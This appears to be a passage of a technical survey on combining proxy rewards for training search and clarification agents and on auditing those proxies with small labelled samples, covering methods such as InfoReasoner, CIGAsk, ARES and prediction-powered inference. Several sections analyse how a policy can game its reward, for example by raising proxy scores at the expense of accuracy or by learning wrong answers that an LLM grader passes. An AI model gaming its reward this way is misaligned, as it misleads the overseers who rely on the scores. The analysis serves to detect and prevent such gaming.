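Relevance, entropy and agreement can all reward a wrong answer, but not always the same one. A developer may therefore combine several proxies and hope that when one rewards a wrong answer, another won't. If the training questions have gold answers, the developer can also combine proxies with correctness. Correctness alone gives no reward for a good search if the model then misreads the results, and it gives full reward for a lucky guess.

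### Sums, gates and strict orders

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a constant and adds the results, so a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another. With a gate, one signal counts only if another passes a test. For example, HiPRAG, a training method for search agents, rewards good search steps only when the final answer is correct and properly formatted (Sun, Wu and Mao, *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, 2026). A strict order ranks answers by correctness first and uses proxies only to break ties.

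The table compares the misleading and cautious pages from the earlier example with an off-topic page that makes the model repeat a stock reply:

| Page | Answer | Entropy reduction | Relevance | Sum | Entropy reduction, if relevance is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Wrong | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0 |
| On-topic, cautious | Right | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| On-topic, false | Wrong | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.96 | 1.06 |

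Entropy reduction alone ranks the off-topic page first. Adding relevance, or using it as a gate, moves that page to last, but the false page then ranks first. No positive weights can rank the cautious page above the false one, because the two are equally relevant and the false page lowers entropy more. A strict order would rank the cautious page first, but it requires the gold answer.

Strict orders and gates also differ when every answer is wrong. Suppose all five rollouts for a question fail, and one has a proxy reward of 0.01 while the others have 0. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation, so that rollout gets an advantage of +2, the same as a single correct answer would get. Giving the proxy a small weight therefore doesn't limit its influence on hard questions. With a gate on correctness, all five rollouts get zero reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

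### When two proxies make the same mistakes

Suppose again that a document's usefulness follows a standard normal distribution and that each proxy equals usefulness plus standard normal noise. If the two noise terms have a correlation of ρ, the average of the proxies has a correlation with usefulness of

1 / √(1 + (1 + ρ)/2).

| Correlation between the errors | Correlation with usefulness | Average usefulness of the best-scoring document in 100 |
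|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.77 |

The last row shows the figures for one proxy alone. A second proxy adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first, and very little if its errors are similar.

Relevance scores and entropy reduction are sometimes wrong in different cases. Repeated keywords can raise a page's relevance score without making the model more certain, and entropy can fall after an irrelevant page if the model gives a stock reply. But a false page that answers the question directly raises both signals, so training on the combined reward is likely to favour it.

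### InfoReasoner's reward

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that entropy reduction can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. Their system, InfoReasoner, therefore trains on a different quantity. It finds the group of sampled answers that matches the gold answer and gives each search a reward of

gain = log P(gold group | question and documents) − log P(gold group | question).

The misleading page lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.05, for a gain of −2.30 with natural logarithms. The cautious page raises it to 0.75, for a gain of 0.41. The total reward for a rollout is

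exact match + λ × average gain per search,

where λ is the weight of the proxy. Hu and colleagues set it to 0.6.

In one of their examples, the model was asked whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The search found a song called "Instinct", and the model wrongly answered no. The gain, which measures only the probability of the right answer, was −0.915 because that probability fell to 40% of its earlier value. Hu and colleagues interpret the negative gain as an increase in uncertainty. But if the model had started evenly split between yes and no, its entropy would have fallen by 0.28 bits, and an entropy reward would have been positive.

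In another example, the search found that Samuel L. Jackson plays the hitman in *The Hitman's Bodyguard*, but the model gave the wrong final answer. The gain was 0.808, so the search earned credit that exact match would not have given.

The reward is a weighted sum, and the gain has no upper limit, so a large gain can outweigh a correct answer. If a search raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%, the gain is 4.5 and adds 2.7 to the reward. A rollout that makes this search and then answers wrongly gets a higher reward than one that makes a useless search and guesses correctly, which gets about 1. That may be a sensible way to teach searching, but it gives less credit for using the results well.

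With 3 billion parameters, InfoReasoner averaged 0.346 on exact match over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.301 for the better version of Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer. With 7 billion parameters, it averaged 0.391, compared with 0.337 for Search-R1 and 0.369 for the best competing system. Hu and colleagues also varied the proxy weight in the smaller model:

| Proxy weight λ | Average exact match |
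|---|---|
| 0 | 0.299 |
| 0.2 | 0.327 |
| 0.4 | 0.315 |
| 0.6 | 0.346 |
| 0.8 | 0.304 |
| 1.0 | 0.320 |

All five runs with the proxy beat the run without it. If the proxy made no difference, the run without it would still come last one time in six, so this is encouraging but fairly weak evidence.

The curve gives little reason to prefer a weight of 0.6. If 0.6 were a real optimum, scores should rise up to it and fall after it, but 0.4 did worse than 0.2, and 1.0 did better than 0.8. The five runs with the proxy have a mean of 0.322 and a standard deviation of 0.016. The run at 0.6 beat the mean by 0.024, while the best of five runs would beat it by about 0.018 on average if the exact weight didn't matter and runs varied by that much.

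That run came first on all seven benchmarks, so its lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. But all seven scores come from one trained model, so a lucky training run could also explain the lead. Hu and colleagues give one score per weight and don't report how much results varied between random seeds. The 0.047 gain they credit to the proxy is the difference between the best run and the run with a weight of zero. The average gain over the five weights is about half as large, at 0.023.

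InfoReasoner needs a gold answer for every training question to compute both exact match and the gain. It only removes the need to label individual documents or searches. The experiments didn't include a version trained on entropy reduction, so they don't show how much accuracy the gold answers added to the proxy.

### Scoring clarifying questions with a frozen model

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a similar gain for questions that an assistant asks its user. Its method, CIGAsk, rewards each question based on how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the gold answer. A frozen reference model computes this probability with and without the reply. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3.

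Scoring questions with a frozen model keeps the standard fixed. If the model being trained scored its own questions, an update could raise a question's reward even though the question was no better.

Li and colleagues tested this on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In one example, the user asks for an operating loss carryforward but doesn't give a year, and the table covers both 2018 and 2019. These are the results with 7 billion parameters:

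| Model that scores the reply | F1 | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Current | 0.607 | 23% | 10% |
| None (no gain reward) | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |

Scoring with the current model was worse than leaving out the gain. Each row comes from a single run, but the difference between the frozen and current models is large.

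The gain can't train a model to decide when to ask, because a rollout in which the model doesn't ask receives no gain. So CIGAsk adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it doesn't ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. Without this bonus, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions. The bonus requires a second gold label for whether each question is ambiguous.

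Even with the bonus, the model often asked unnecessarily. Only 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, the opening question was clear in about three in five of the conversations where the model asked something.

Changing the size of the bonus had an uneven effect, as changing InfoReasoner's proxy weight did. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. Each setting was run only once, so some of the lead at 0.3 may be due to chance.

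The reward also depends on the user's reply, so a good question can lose its reward if the user answers it badly. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate users, and a 7-billion-parameter simulator worked almost as well. With a 3-billion-parameter one, F1 fell to 0.677. In a check of eight conversations, the 3-billion-parameter simulator's reply matched the user's intent only once.

### Rewarding the decision to search

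CIGAsk and InfoReasoner reward an assistant for what it learns, but an assistant should also be rewarded for not searching when it already knows enough. Sun and colleagues reward decisions to search and decisions not to, using short tests they call local probes, which estimate how reliable the model's next conclusion would be.

Before training, Sun and colleagues collect 50,000 points at which a model searched. At each point, the model writes 32 conclusions without seeing the search results, and a judge model checks them against a reference conclusion. To roughly calibrate the model's confidence, they then fit a curve that converts its uncertainty (the average negative log-probability per token) into the share of conclusions that were right.

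During training, the current policy writes new conclusions at each step, and the curve converts their average uncertainty into a reliability between 0 and 1. The scores are:

- **For not searching:** reliability minus a fixed reference value
- **For searching:** reliability with the retrieved documents minus reliability without them

Suppose the reference value is 0.5. If reliability is 0.8, proceeding without a search scores 0.3. A search that raises reliability from 0.45 to 0.75 also scores 0.3, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 scores 0.02. The reward is 0.2 times the average of these scores over the rollout's steps, plus 0.8 if the answer is correct and 0.2 if the format is right.

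With 7 billion parameters, the policy scored 69.3% on containment match, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG. It made 21% fewer searches on single-step questions and 7% more on multi-step ones. HiPRAG uses a gate and this method uses a sum, but the two methods also score steps differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether a gate or a sum is better.

The calibration curve mattered more than the probes alone. These results are for a model with 3 billion parameters:

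| Reward added to correctness and format | Containment match |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Both scores, using uncalibrated confidence | 61.9% |
| Score for searching only | 62.3% |
| Score for not searching only | 63.4% |
| Both scores | 65.9% |

Uncalibrated confidence added 0.7 points, while calibrated reliability added 4.7. Calibration needs labels only once, but the resulting curve describes the model before training. If training makes the policy more confident without making it more accurate, the curve will overstate the policy's reliability.

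To check for this, Sun and colleagues had another judge model assess conclusions from 10,000 searches by the trained policy. Accuracy still rose with estimated reliability, and larger increases in estimated reliability went with larger increases in accuracy. The estimates were therefore still useful for ranking conclusions, though they could have been overconfident.

### Keeping correctness above the proxies

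*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to add proxies without letting them outweigh correctness. The task is text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The usual reward is 1 if the query returns the same output as a gold query and 0 otherwise.

This reward misses some errors. A model asked how many female students are enrolled might write a query that includes an unnecessary table of courses and still returns the right number. By the paper's theorem, if queries with and without an error have the same average reward, they also have the same average advantage, so training has no systematic tendency to remove the error.

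Automatic checks can find some of these errors. For example, a program can test whether a filter matches any rows. The nine checks that need only the database detect 45% to 60% of semantic errors in about 30 milliseconds per query. But such checks raise false alarms. The share of correct alarms ranged from 38% to 100% across 14 detectors, including five that use a language model.

To limit the damage, Nair and colleagues give execution success a weight α of at least 0.5 and let the weights of the checks add up to at most 1 − α. Each check gives a score between 0 and 1. The worst case is then easy to compute:

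- A correct query that fails every check by mistake scores α.
- A failing query that passes every check scores at most 1 − α.

With α = 0.6, these scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the correct query wins. With α = 0.4, the failing query could win. The two can tie at α = 0.5, so α must be above 0.5 to always rank the correct query higher.

The reliability reward from Sun and colleagues passes the same test. A correct answer scores at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a wrong one scores at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the process weight is raised from 0.2 to 0.4, a correct answer can score as low as 0.4 and a wrong one as high as 0.6, so a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Accuracy fell from 65.9% to 64.5% at that weight, but this may be a coincidence, since actual scores are probably rarely that extreme.

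The bound applies to individual queries, not to averages over many questions. If correctness has weight α = 0.6 and the checks have weight 0.4, a model that is right 70% of the time with an average check score of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.62, while one that is right 65% of the time with an average check score of 0.7 gets 0.67. A model that could always write a correct query would still do best by writing one, but a weaker model can get a higher reward by giving up some accuracy to satisfy the checks.

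In simulated training with the execution reward alone, errors that never affected the output still occurred at their original rate of 20% after 2,000 steps. When 30% of the errors affected the output, the error rate after 500 steps was 5.4% with the execution reward alone, 2.1% with the checks added, and 3.3% when the checks were noisy. The simulated policy consisted of two error probabilities, so the result illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how a language model would exploit the checks.

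Nair and colleagues also note that several checks need no gold query, so developers could use them to train on live questions. But the bound depends on the execution reward, which needs a gold query. Without that reward, correctness doesn't count toward the score, so a failing query can score higher than a correct one.

### A four-part reward for software tasks

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) combine gates with a sum to train a model called CLARITI, which asks clarifying questions before a coding agent starts work. Running the agent for every set of questions would take too much computing, so they reward four properties of the questions instead:

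1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the task description doesn't already answer
2. **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions about other tasks
3. **Answerability:** the share that the full version of the task description answers
4. **Task relevance:** the average importance of the information requested

A set that fails any stage gets a reward of zero and skips the later stages. Otherwise, its reward is the average of the four scores.

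The diversity stage guards against template questions. After supervised training, the model often asked for software versions or steps to reproduce a problem, whatever the task. These questions are rarely redundant and users can often answer them, so they would score well in the other stages. The diversity stage compares each question with those the model wrote for other tasks in the same training batch.

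Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the questions on 250 software tasks with missing information:

| Questions from | Tasks solved | Answerability | Relevance | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| Supervised training only | 24.2% | 0.382 | 0.583 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 0.613 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 0.596 | 2.2 |
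| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 0.622 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 0.580 | 5.1 |

CLARITI solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the answerability and relevance rewards both matter. But the measured scores explain the results poorly, since the model with only supervised training had higher answerability than CLARITI and solved far fewer tasks. This may be partly because it asked half as many questions and so could recover less information.

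These rewards don't need gold code, but they need the full task description. The developers had it because they removed the missing information themselves. A live system doesn't know what a user has left out, so it could measure redundancy and diversity but not this kind of answerability.

### A few true rewards and many estimates

A live system may still observe some true rewards. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each question to one of several language models. The system observes the true reward only for the model it chose. A predictor trained on past data estimates how well some related models would have done, and these estimates serve as surrogate rewards.

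One of their algorithms pools the true and surrogate rewards to train a single learner, after subtracting an estimate of the predictor's bias. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best model, grows at most in proportion to

√(dKT / (m + 1)) + ε√(K²T / (m + 1)),

ignoring logarithms. Here K is the number of models, T the number of questions, d the number of features describing each question, m the number of surrogate rewards per question and ε a limit on their noise. Without surrogate rewards, the bound is √(dKT). Three accurate surrogate rewards per question would halve it, but noisy ones could make pooling worse than ignoring them.

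A second algorithm runs two learners, one that uses only true rewards and another that pools them with proxy rewards. It mixes their choices and gradually shifts towards whichever appears to be doing better. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's bound is the smaller of the two learners' bounds.

The experiments support keeping the learners separate. These are average utilities, meaning accuracy minus a penalty for cost, on two routing benchmarks:

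| Method | SPROUT, low cost penalty | SPROUT, high | RouterBench, low | RouterBench, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards only (LinUCB) | 0.758 | 0.611 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Pooled | 0.723 | 0.541 | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| Separate learners | 0.772 | 0.627 | 0.675 | 0.547 |
| True rewards for every model | 0.796 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.566 |

Pooling did worse than ignoring the surrogate rewards in three of these four cases. The separate learners did better in all four, though their lead over the best standard algorithm using only true rewards was smaller (0.007 to 0.024).

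The theory assumes that the predictor's bias for each model is the same for every question, but Sridhar and colleagues found that its errors depended on the question. The algorithm also uses surrogate rewards when evaluating the pooling learner, so overestimates could make that learner look better than it is. The algorithm receives one true reward per question, far more than most question-answering assistants are likely to receive.

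### Recovering a hidden reward from feedback

Interaction-grounded learning deals with systems that never observe a true reward. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, consider a learner that sees a context, takes an action and receives feedback, such as a gesture or a brain signal, without knowing which feedback is good. They prove that it can recover a hidden reward of 0 or 1 under three conditions:

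- The feedback contains information about the reward.
- Once the reward is fixed, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action.
- Random actions usually fail.

The learner trains a policy together with a decoder that estimates reward from feedback. It searches for the pair in which the policy's average decoded reward exceeds that of random actions by the most.

Suppose an assistant chooses among ten replies, of which one is right, and users say thanks after 80% of right replies and 30% of wrong ones. If the decoder counts thanks as 1, a policy with accuracy V has an average decoded reward of 0.8V + 0.3(1 − V) = 0.3 + 0.5V. Random replies are right 10% of the time, so the policy's advantage over them is

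0.5 × (V − 0.1).

The advantage rises with accuracy, even though the assistant never receives a correct answer. If the best available policy is right 70% of the time, its advantage is 0.30.

The decoder could also get the meaning backwards and count the absence of thanks as 1. The best policy would then always be wrong, with an advantage of −0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.05. The right interpretation gives a larger advantage, 0.30, so the learner chooses it. With only two possible replies, random choices are right half the time. A policy that is always right and one that is always wrong then have the same advantage of 0.25 under opposite decoders, so the learner can't tell them apart.

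Learning this way can require many random actions. Xie and colleagues' algorithm starts with 2K²/η² of them, where K is the number of possible actions and η is the margin in the third condition. In the example, η is at most 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so the assistant would give its first 5,000 users random replies, and 90% of those replies would be wrong.

The second condition is also hard to meet. It requires users to thank the assistant for 30% of wrong replies regardless of the question or how the reply sounds, but people may be more likely to thank it for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Entropy used as feedback would also fail the condition, because a wrong answer can have high or low entropy depending on the page the model has just read.

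*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the condition so that feedback may depend on the action as well as the reward. Users can then react differently to different replies, but for a given reply that is correct, or one that is incorrect, their reaction must still not depend on the question. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) keeps the original condition and trains the decoder with an objective based on mutual information to enforce it. Hu, Farnia and Leung report better results than the earlier algorithm, but a decoded reward can satisfy the condition without measuring correctness. If users thank the assistant for sounding sure, the decoder may recover the assistant's confidence instead. A small set of replies with gold labels could reveal this by showing how often users say thanks after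 confident wrong answers.

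## Checking a proxy against a labelled sample

A developer can check how well a proxy tracks correctness by drawing a small sample of the system's answers, having a trusted source label each one as correct or incorrect, and comparing those labels with the proxy scores. A few hundred labels can be enough, whereas training on gold labels may take tens of thousands. The result depends on which answers the developer samples and on how the comparison treats different questions.

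### Measures of agreement

Suppose an audit covers 200 answers, of which 136 are right and 64 are wrong. AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 8,704 pairs. Only the order within each pair matters, so a proxy that overstates every answer's chance of being right by 20 points has the same AUROC as an accurate one. AUROC can also stay high when the top-scoring answers are wrong. If two wrong answers have the highest scores, they lower AUROC by at most 0.03, but best-of-n selection would choose them first.

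Kendall's tau also uses only the order, but it can handle degrees of quality, such as F1 scores or the average accuracies of several systems. It is awkward for yes-or-no labels because most pairs are ties. The 200 answers form 19,900 pairs, and in 11,196 of them both answers are right or both are wrong. If ties count in the denominator, even a perfect proxy has a tau of 0.44, so published values are comparable only if they were calculated with the same rule for ties.

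A calibration curve plots the share of right answers in each group of similarly scored answers against the group's average proxy score. If 50 answers have scores near 0.95 and only 36 are right, the proxy is overconfident in that range. Calibration matters for a policy that compares the score with a fixed threshold, such as one that stops when the chance of being right is below one half. But a calibrated proxy may still be unable to separate right answers from wrong ones. Because 68% of the answers in this sample are right, a proxy that gives every answer a score of 0.68 is perfectly calibrated on it but has an AUROC of 0.5.

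The curve also needs more labels than a single number does. With 50 answers in a group, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points. Relevance scores and entropy reductions aren't probabilities, so the developer first has to convert them to probabilities. Sun and colleagues did this for their model's uncertainty by fitting a curve.

### Comparing actions on the same question

All three measures can mislead if they mix questions. In this example, a model tries two actions many times on each of three questions:

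| Question | Action | Average proxy score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answer at once | 0.90 | 95% |
| Easy | Search first | 0.95 | 90% |
| Medium | Answer at once | 0.60 | 65% |
| Medium | Search first | 0.65 | 60% |
| Hard | Answer at once | 0.30 | 35% |
| Hard | Search first | 0.35 | 30% |

Over the six rows, the proxy and accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 and a tau of 0.60, because both are high on the easy question and low on the hard one. Yet on every question, the proxy gives the less accurate action a higher score. A policy that follows the proxy is right 60% of the time, compared with 65% for one that does the opposite.

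A decision policy can't choose its questions, so the comparison that matters is between actions on the same question. Group-relative training already makes this comparison, so a high score shared by all the rollouts for an easy question has no effect.

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a reward that multiplies one term by an estimate of how much the model needs to search. The estimate is the same for every rollout on a question. If all the rollouts searched, answered correctly and had the same search penalty, the estimate doesn't change which ones training favours. It can matter in mixed groups, for example when one rollout searched and another answered without searching.

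The GroGU correlations are closer to how a reward is used than the eRAG correlations, because they compare different documents for the same question rather than different questions. To check a proxy within questions, a developer can draw several rollouts per question, label them all, and count how often the proxy scores a correct answer above an incorrect one for the same question.

Labels are most useful on questions of medium difficulty, because the check compares right and wrong answers to the same question. With five rollouts, the chance of getting both is 94% for a question the model gets right half the time, but only 23% for one it gets right 95% of the time.

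### Choosing which answers to label

An audit of the starting model covers only the kinds of answer that model tends to give, so the developer has to repeat the audit on the trained policy's output. Before training, the developer can best preview that output by over-sampling the answers with the highest proxy scores, because training will make them more common.

In the earlier example, one document in 200 was useless but scored far above the rest. A random sample of 200 documents has a 37% chance of containing none of these bad pages. A collection of 10,000 documents contains about 50 of them, practically all among the 100 documents with the highest scores, so labelling 20 documents drawn from those 100 would find about ten.

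When an audit over-samples some answers, the labels must be weighted to estimate the proxy's average error. Suppose the developer labels 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring answers and 100 of the other 9,000, and the proxy overstates correctness by an average of 0.30 in the first set and 0.10 in the second. The unweighted average error is 0.20, but weighting each label by the number of answers it represents (10 or 90) gives the correct figure, 0.12. The 0.30 error among the highest-scoring answers is still worth reporting, because a policy trained on the proxy will move towards answers like those.

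Even this preview is incomplete, because training can find high-scoring answers that the starting model almost never gives.

### Reward accuracy during training

A developer can also repeat the audit at regular intervals during training. A program compares the proxy rewards of some new rollouts with the rewards that gold labels would have given, and records how many match. He et al. used this measure, called reward accuracy, to track the collapse of majority-vote training. Questions with short gold answers can be reused at every checkpoint, provided the policy never trains on them. For open-ended questions, people have to judge the new answers each time.

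With 100 labelled rollouts and a reward accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a fall to 75% would be obvious but a fall to 87% would not. Reward accuracy also needs a baseline. If the policy is right 95% of the time, giving every answer a reward of 1 has a reward accuracy of 95% but gives the policy no signal to learn from.

Cheng and colleagues followed two scoring models in a similar way. These are small predictors that read the policy's internal activations. One estimates whether the policy can answer a question without searching, and the other whether its answer depends on the documents it retrieved. The researchers compared scorers that stayed as they were at the start with scorers that they refitted about every 25 updates. At checkpoint 150, the AUROC values on a set of multi-step questions were:

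| What the scorer predicts | Model size | Never refitted | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer without searching | 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Can answer without searching | 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Answer depends on the documents | 3 billion | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Answer depends on the documents | 7 billion | 0.61 | 0.89 |

By then, the first frozen scorer was no better than guessing. Without refitting, the smaller policy was only slightly less accurate (35.7% compared with 36.8%), but it searched 3.2 times per question instead of 2.8. Its accuracy probably fell so little because the reward also included a check against the gold answer, which a system without gold answers would not have.

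### Estimating accuracy from a proxy and a few labels

An audit can also improve the estimate of how accurate the policy is. Labels alone give an unbiased estimate, but a small sample leaves a wide margin. The proxy covers every logged answer but may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the labelled answers to measure the proxy's average error and subtracting it:

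corrected estimate = average proxy over the unlabelled answers − average of (proxy − correctness) over the labelled answers.

Suppose 10,000 logged answers have an average proxy score of 0.82. In another 200 answers from the same logs, which people have labelled, the proxy averages 0.80 and correctness 0.68. The proxy is therefore 0.12 too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70. The 95% margin is

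1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between proxy and correctness, n the number of labelled answers, v the standard deviation of the proxy and N the number of unlabelled answers. With s = 0.40, the margin is about 0.055. The term with N adds almost nothing because N is so large.

The 200 labels alone give an estimate of 0.68 with a margin of 0.065. Reaching a margin of 0.055 without the proxy would take about 272 labels, so the proxy saves about 72 labels. A better proxy, with s = 0.20, would reduce the margin to 0.028, which would otherwise take almost 1,100 labels. If s exceeds 0.47, the standard deviation of correctness in this example, using the proxy widens the margin.

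A proxy that is high on easy questions and low on hard ones correlates with correctness across questions, so it helps to estimate a policy's average accuracy. This is true even if, as in the table of six actions, the proxy always gives the worse action the higher score. Training a policy on such a proxy can be harmful, because the policy is rewarded more for the worse action.

The method requires the labelled and unlabelled answers to be independent random draws from the same distribution, and the proxy to be developed on other data. Answers that users complained about are not a random sample, and over-sampled answers need weights. If a developer tunes a grader on the 200 labelled answers, the grader will look more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction will usually be too small.

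Labels from before training don't meet the requirement either, because training can change the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy overstated correctness by 0.12 before training, and training raises the average proxy score to 0.95. Subtracting the old error gives an estimated accuracy of 0.83. But if the proxy now overstates correctness by 0.35, accuracy has fallen to 0.60.

### ARES

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to retrieval systems. A language model first writes questions and answers from the system's documents, including some deliberately wrong answers. ARES uses them to train three small judge models, which check whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. It then uses 150 to 300 human labels to correct the judges' averages. The method did not work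 well enough with fewer than 150 labels.

To test the ranking, the researchers built nine artificial systems for each of six datasets, with known success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. Kendall's tau, averaged over the datasets and the two kinds of relevance, was 0.83 with 150 labelled outputs from each system and no judge, 0.88 with the judges alone, and 0.92 with the judges and 300 labels. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.83 means about three pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.92 means one or two were.

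ARES saves labels by using the same 300 for all nine systems. This departs from the sampling requirement, because a judge may make different errors on different systems. Under the formula above, a shared correction would also shift every system's score equally, leaving their order unchanged. The improvement from 0.88 to 0.92 must therefore come from something else in how ARES applies the method.

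Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ranked ten real combinations of retriever and language model. Tau averaged 0.91 for passages and 0.97 for answers. The true label for an answer was whether it contained the gold answer. The 95% intervals were 6 to 7 points wide on average and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. Judges trained on English questions did not generalize to very different tasks, where tau was 0.33 for other languages and 0.28 for computer code.

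A judge can be unreliable on individual answers and still yield an accurate average after correction. On a set of dialogues, the faithfulness judge was right about only 62.5% of answers, but the corrected estimate of the share of faithful answers was 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%. If the same judge were used to reward individual answers, it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

### Language models as graders of correctness

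When human labels are too expensive, developers often ask a language model whether an answer is correct. The model's judgments are a second proxy, so they also need to be checked.

How often a grader agrees with people depends on what it has to judge. In *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), GPT-4 agreed with human labels for 93% of answers about a car manual when it judged whether the documents supported the answer. When it had to pick out the relevant parts of the documents, agreement was 78%, on 40 examples that the researchers labelled themselves.

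The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that called every answer supported could be right at least 80% of the time. Only 1% to 20% of the answers in each RAGBench dataset contain unsupported claims.

Friel and colleagues found that a small model trained on RAGBench made these judgements better than language models that only received instructions. But GPT-4 labelled both the training and test data, so the comparison partly measures how well the small model imitates GPT-4.

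Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured what happens when developers take a cheap grader's scores at face value. Five chatbots answered 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano graded the answers, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied reference scores between 0 and 1. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's average reference score from the cheap grades:

| Method | Typical error | 95% intervals that contained the reference value | Pairs of chatbots in the right order |
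|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap grades as they are | 0.083 | 0% | 90.9% |
| Calibrated on a labelled part | 0.023 | about 95% | 91.8% |
| Calibrated, allowing for answer length | 0.026 | about 95% | 94.4% |

The uncorrected intervals missed the reference value in all 50 runs. More answers wouldn't have helped, because a larger sample only narrows the interval around the same wrong number. Calibration uses the labelled answers to fit a curve from the grader's scores to the reference scores, then applies that curve to every answer. It mainly corrected the size of the scores and improved the ranking much less. Adjusting for answer length helped the ranking, as expected if the grader favours long answers regardless of quality.

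The reference scores also come from a language model and measure general quality. The experiment therefore shows that a few grades from an expensive grader can correct a cheap one, but it doesn't show that either grader's scores match human judgments of correctness.

A curve fitted to one chatbot's answers may be wrong for another's. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 answers from each new policy and testing whether the average error is still zero. Three of the four other chatbots passed. The fourth, instructed to be unhelpful, failed because its calibrated grades were 0.31 too high on average. The table's first two numerical columns exclude this chatbot, so the good coverage applies only to policies for which the calibration still holds.

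They also found that GPT-4o mini overrated its own computer programs by 0.065, a smaller error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.40, as in the earlier calculation, 50 labels give a margin of 0.11. An audit that small would catch the unhelpful chatbot but could easily miss the self-grading error. Overrated answers at the top of the scale can also cancel out underrated ones further down, giving an average error of zero, so it is safer to test each range of scores separately.

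An older correction uses the grader's error rates:

true accuracy = (share the grader passes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a grader passes 90% of right answers, fails 70% of wrong ones (so passes 30% of them) and passes 72% of all answers, true accuracy is (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 70%.

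In a test on pairs of chatbot answers, this older correction had a typical error of 0.061, compared with 0.004 for calibration. But calibration became biased by 0.14 when one outcome made up 30% or 70% of the labelled sample instead of about half, while the older correction stayed accurate.

The older correction is therefore useful when training has changed the policy's accuracy, but only if the grader's error rates have stayed the same. Training against the grader can change them. If a policy with 60% accuracy learns to write wrong answers that the grader passes 60% of the time instead of 30%, the grader would pass 78% of the policy's answers. The formula with the old rates would then estimate its accuracy at 80%.

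### AdaKP: testing an entropy score before training

Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, audited an entropy score before using it in training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths, adding short hints to each problem. The hints came from the gold solutions, and each problem typically had five to seven. AdaKP chooses which hints to show by how much each one lowers the model's uncertainty:

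score = average token entropy without the hint − average token entropy with it.

The average covers the first 50 tokens of the response and uses only the 20 most likely options for each token.

The proxy had to predict leave-one-out accuracy, which is how much the model's accuracy falls when one hint is removed from the full set. Measuring this drop took 32 attempts at the problem for each set of hints and about 200 seconds per call, compared with 2 seconds for the entropy score. Meng and colleagues decided in advance that the Spearman correlation (a correlation computed on ranks) had to exceed 0.6, with its 95% interval above 0.4.

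| Score | Correlation with leave-one-out accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.02 | −0.13 to 0.17 | Fail |
| Maximum probability | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.55 | Fail |
| Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.66 | Fail |
| Entropy reduction | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.78 | Pass |

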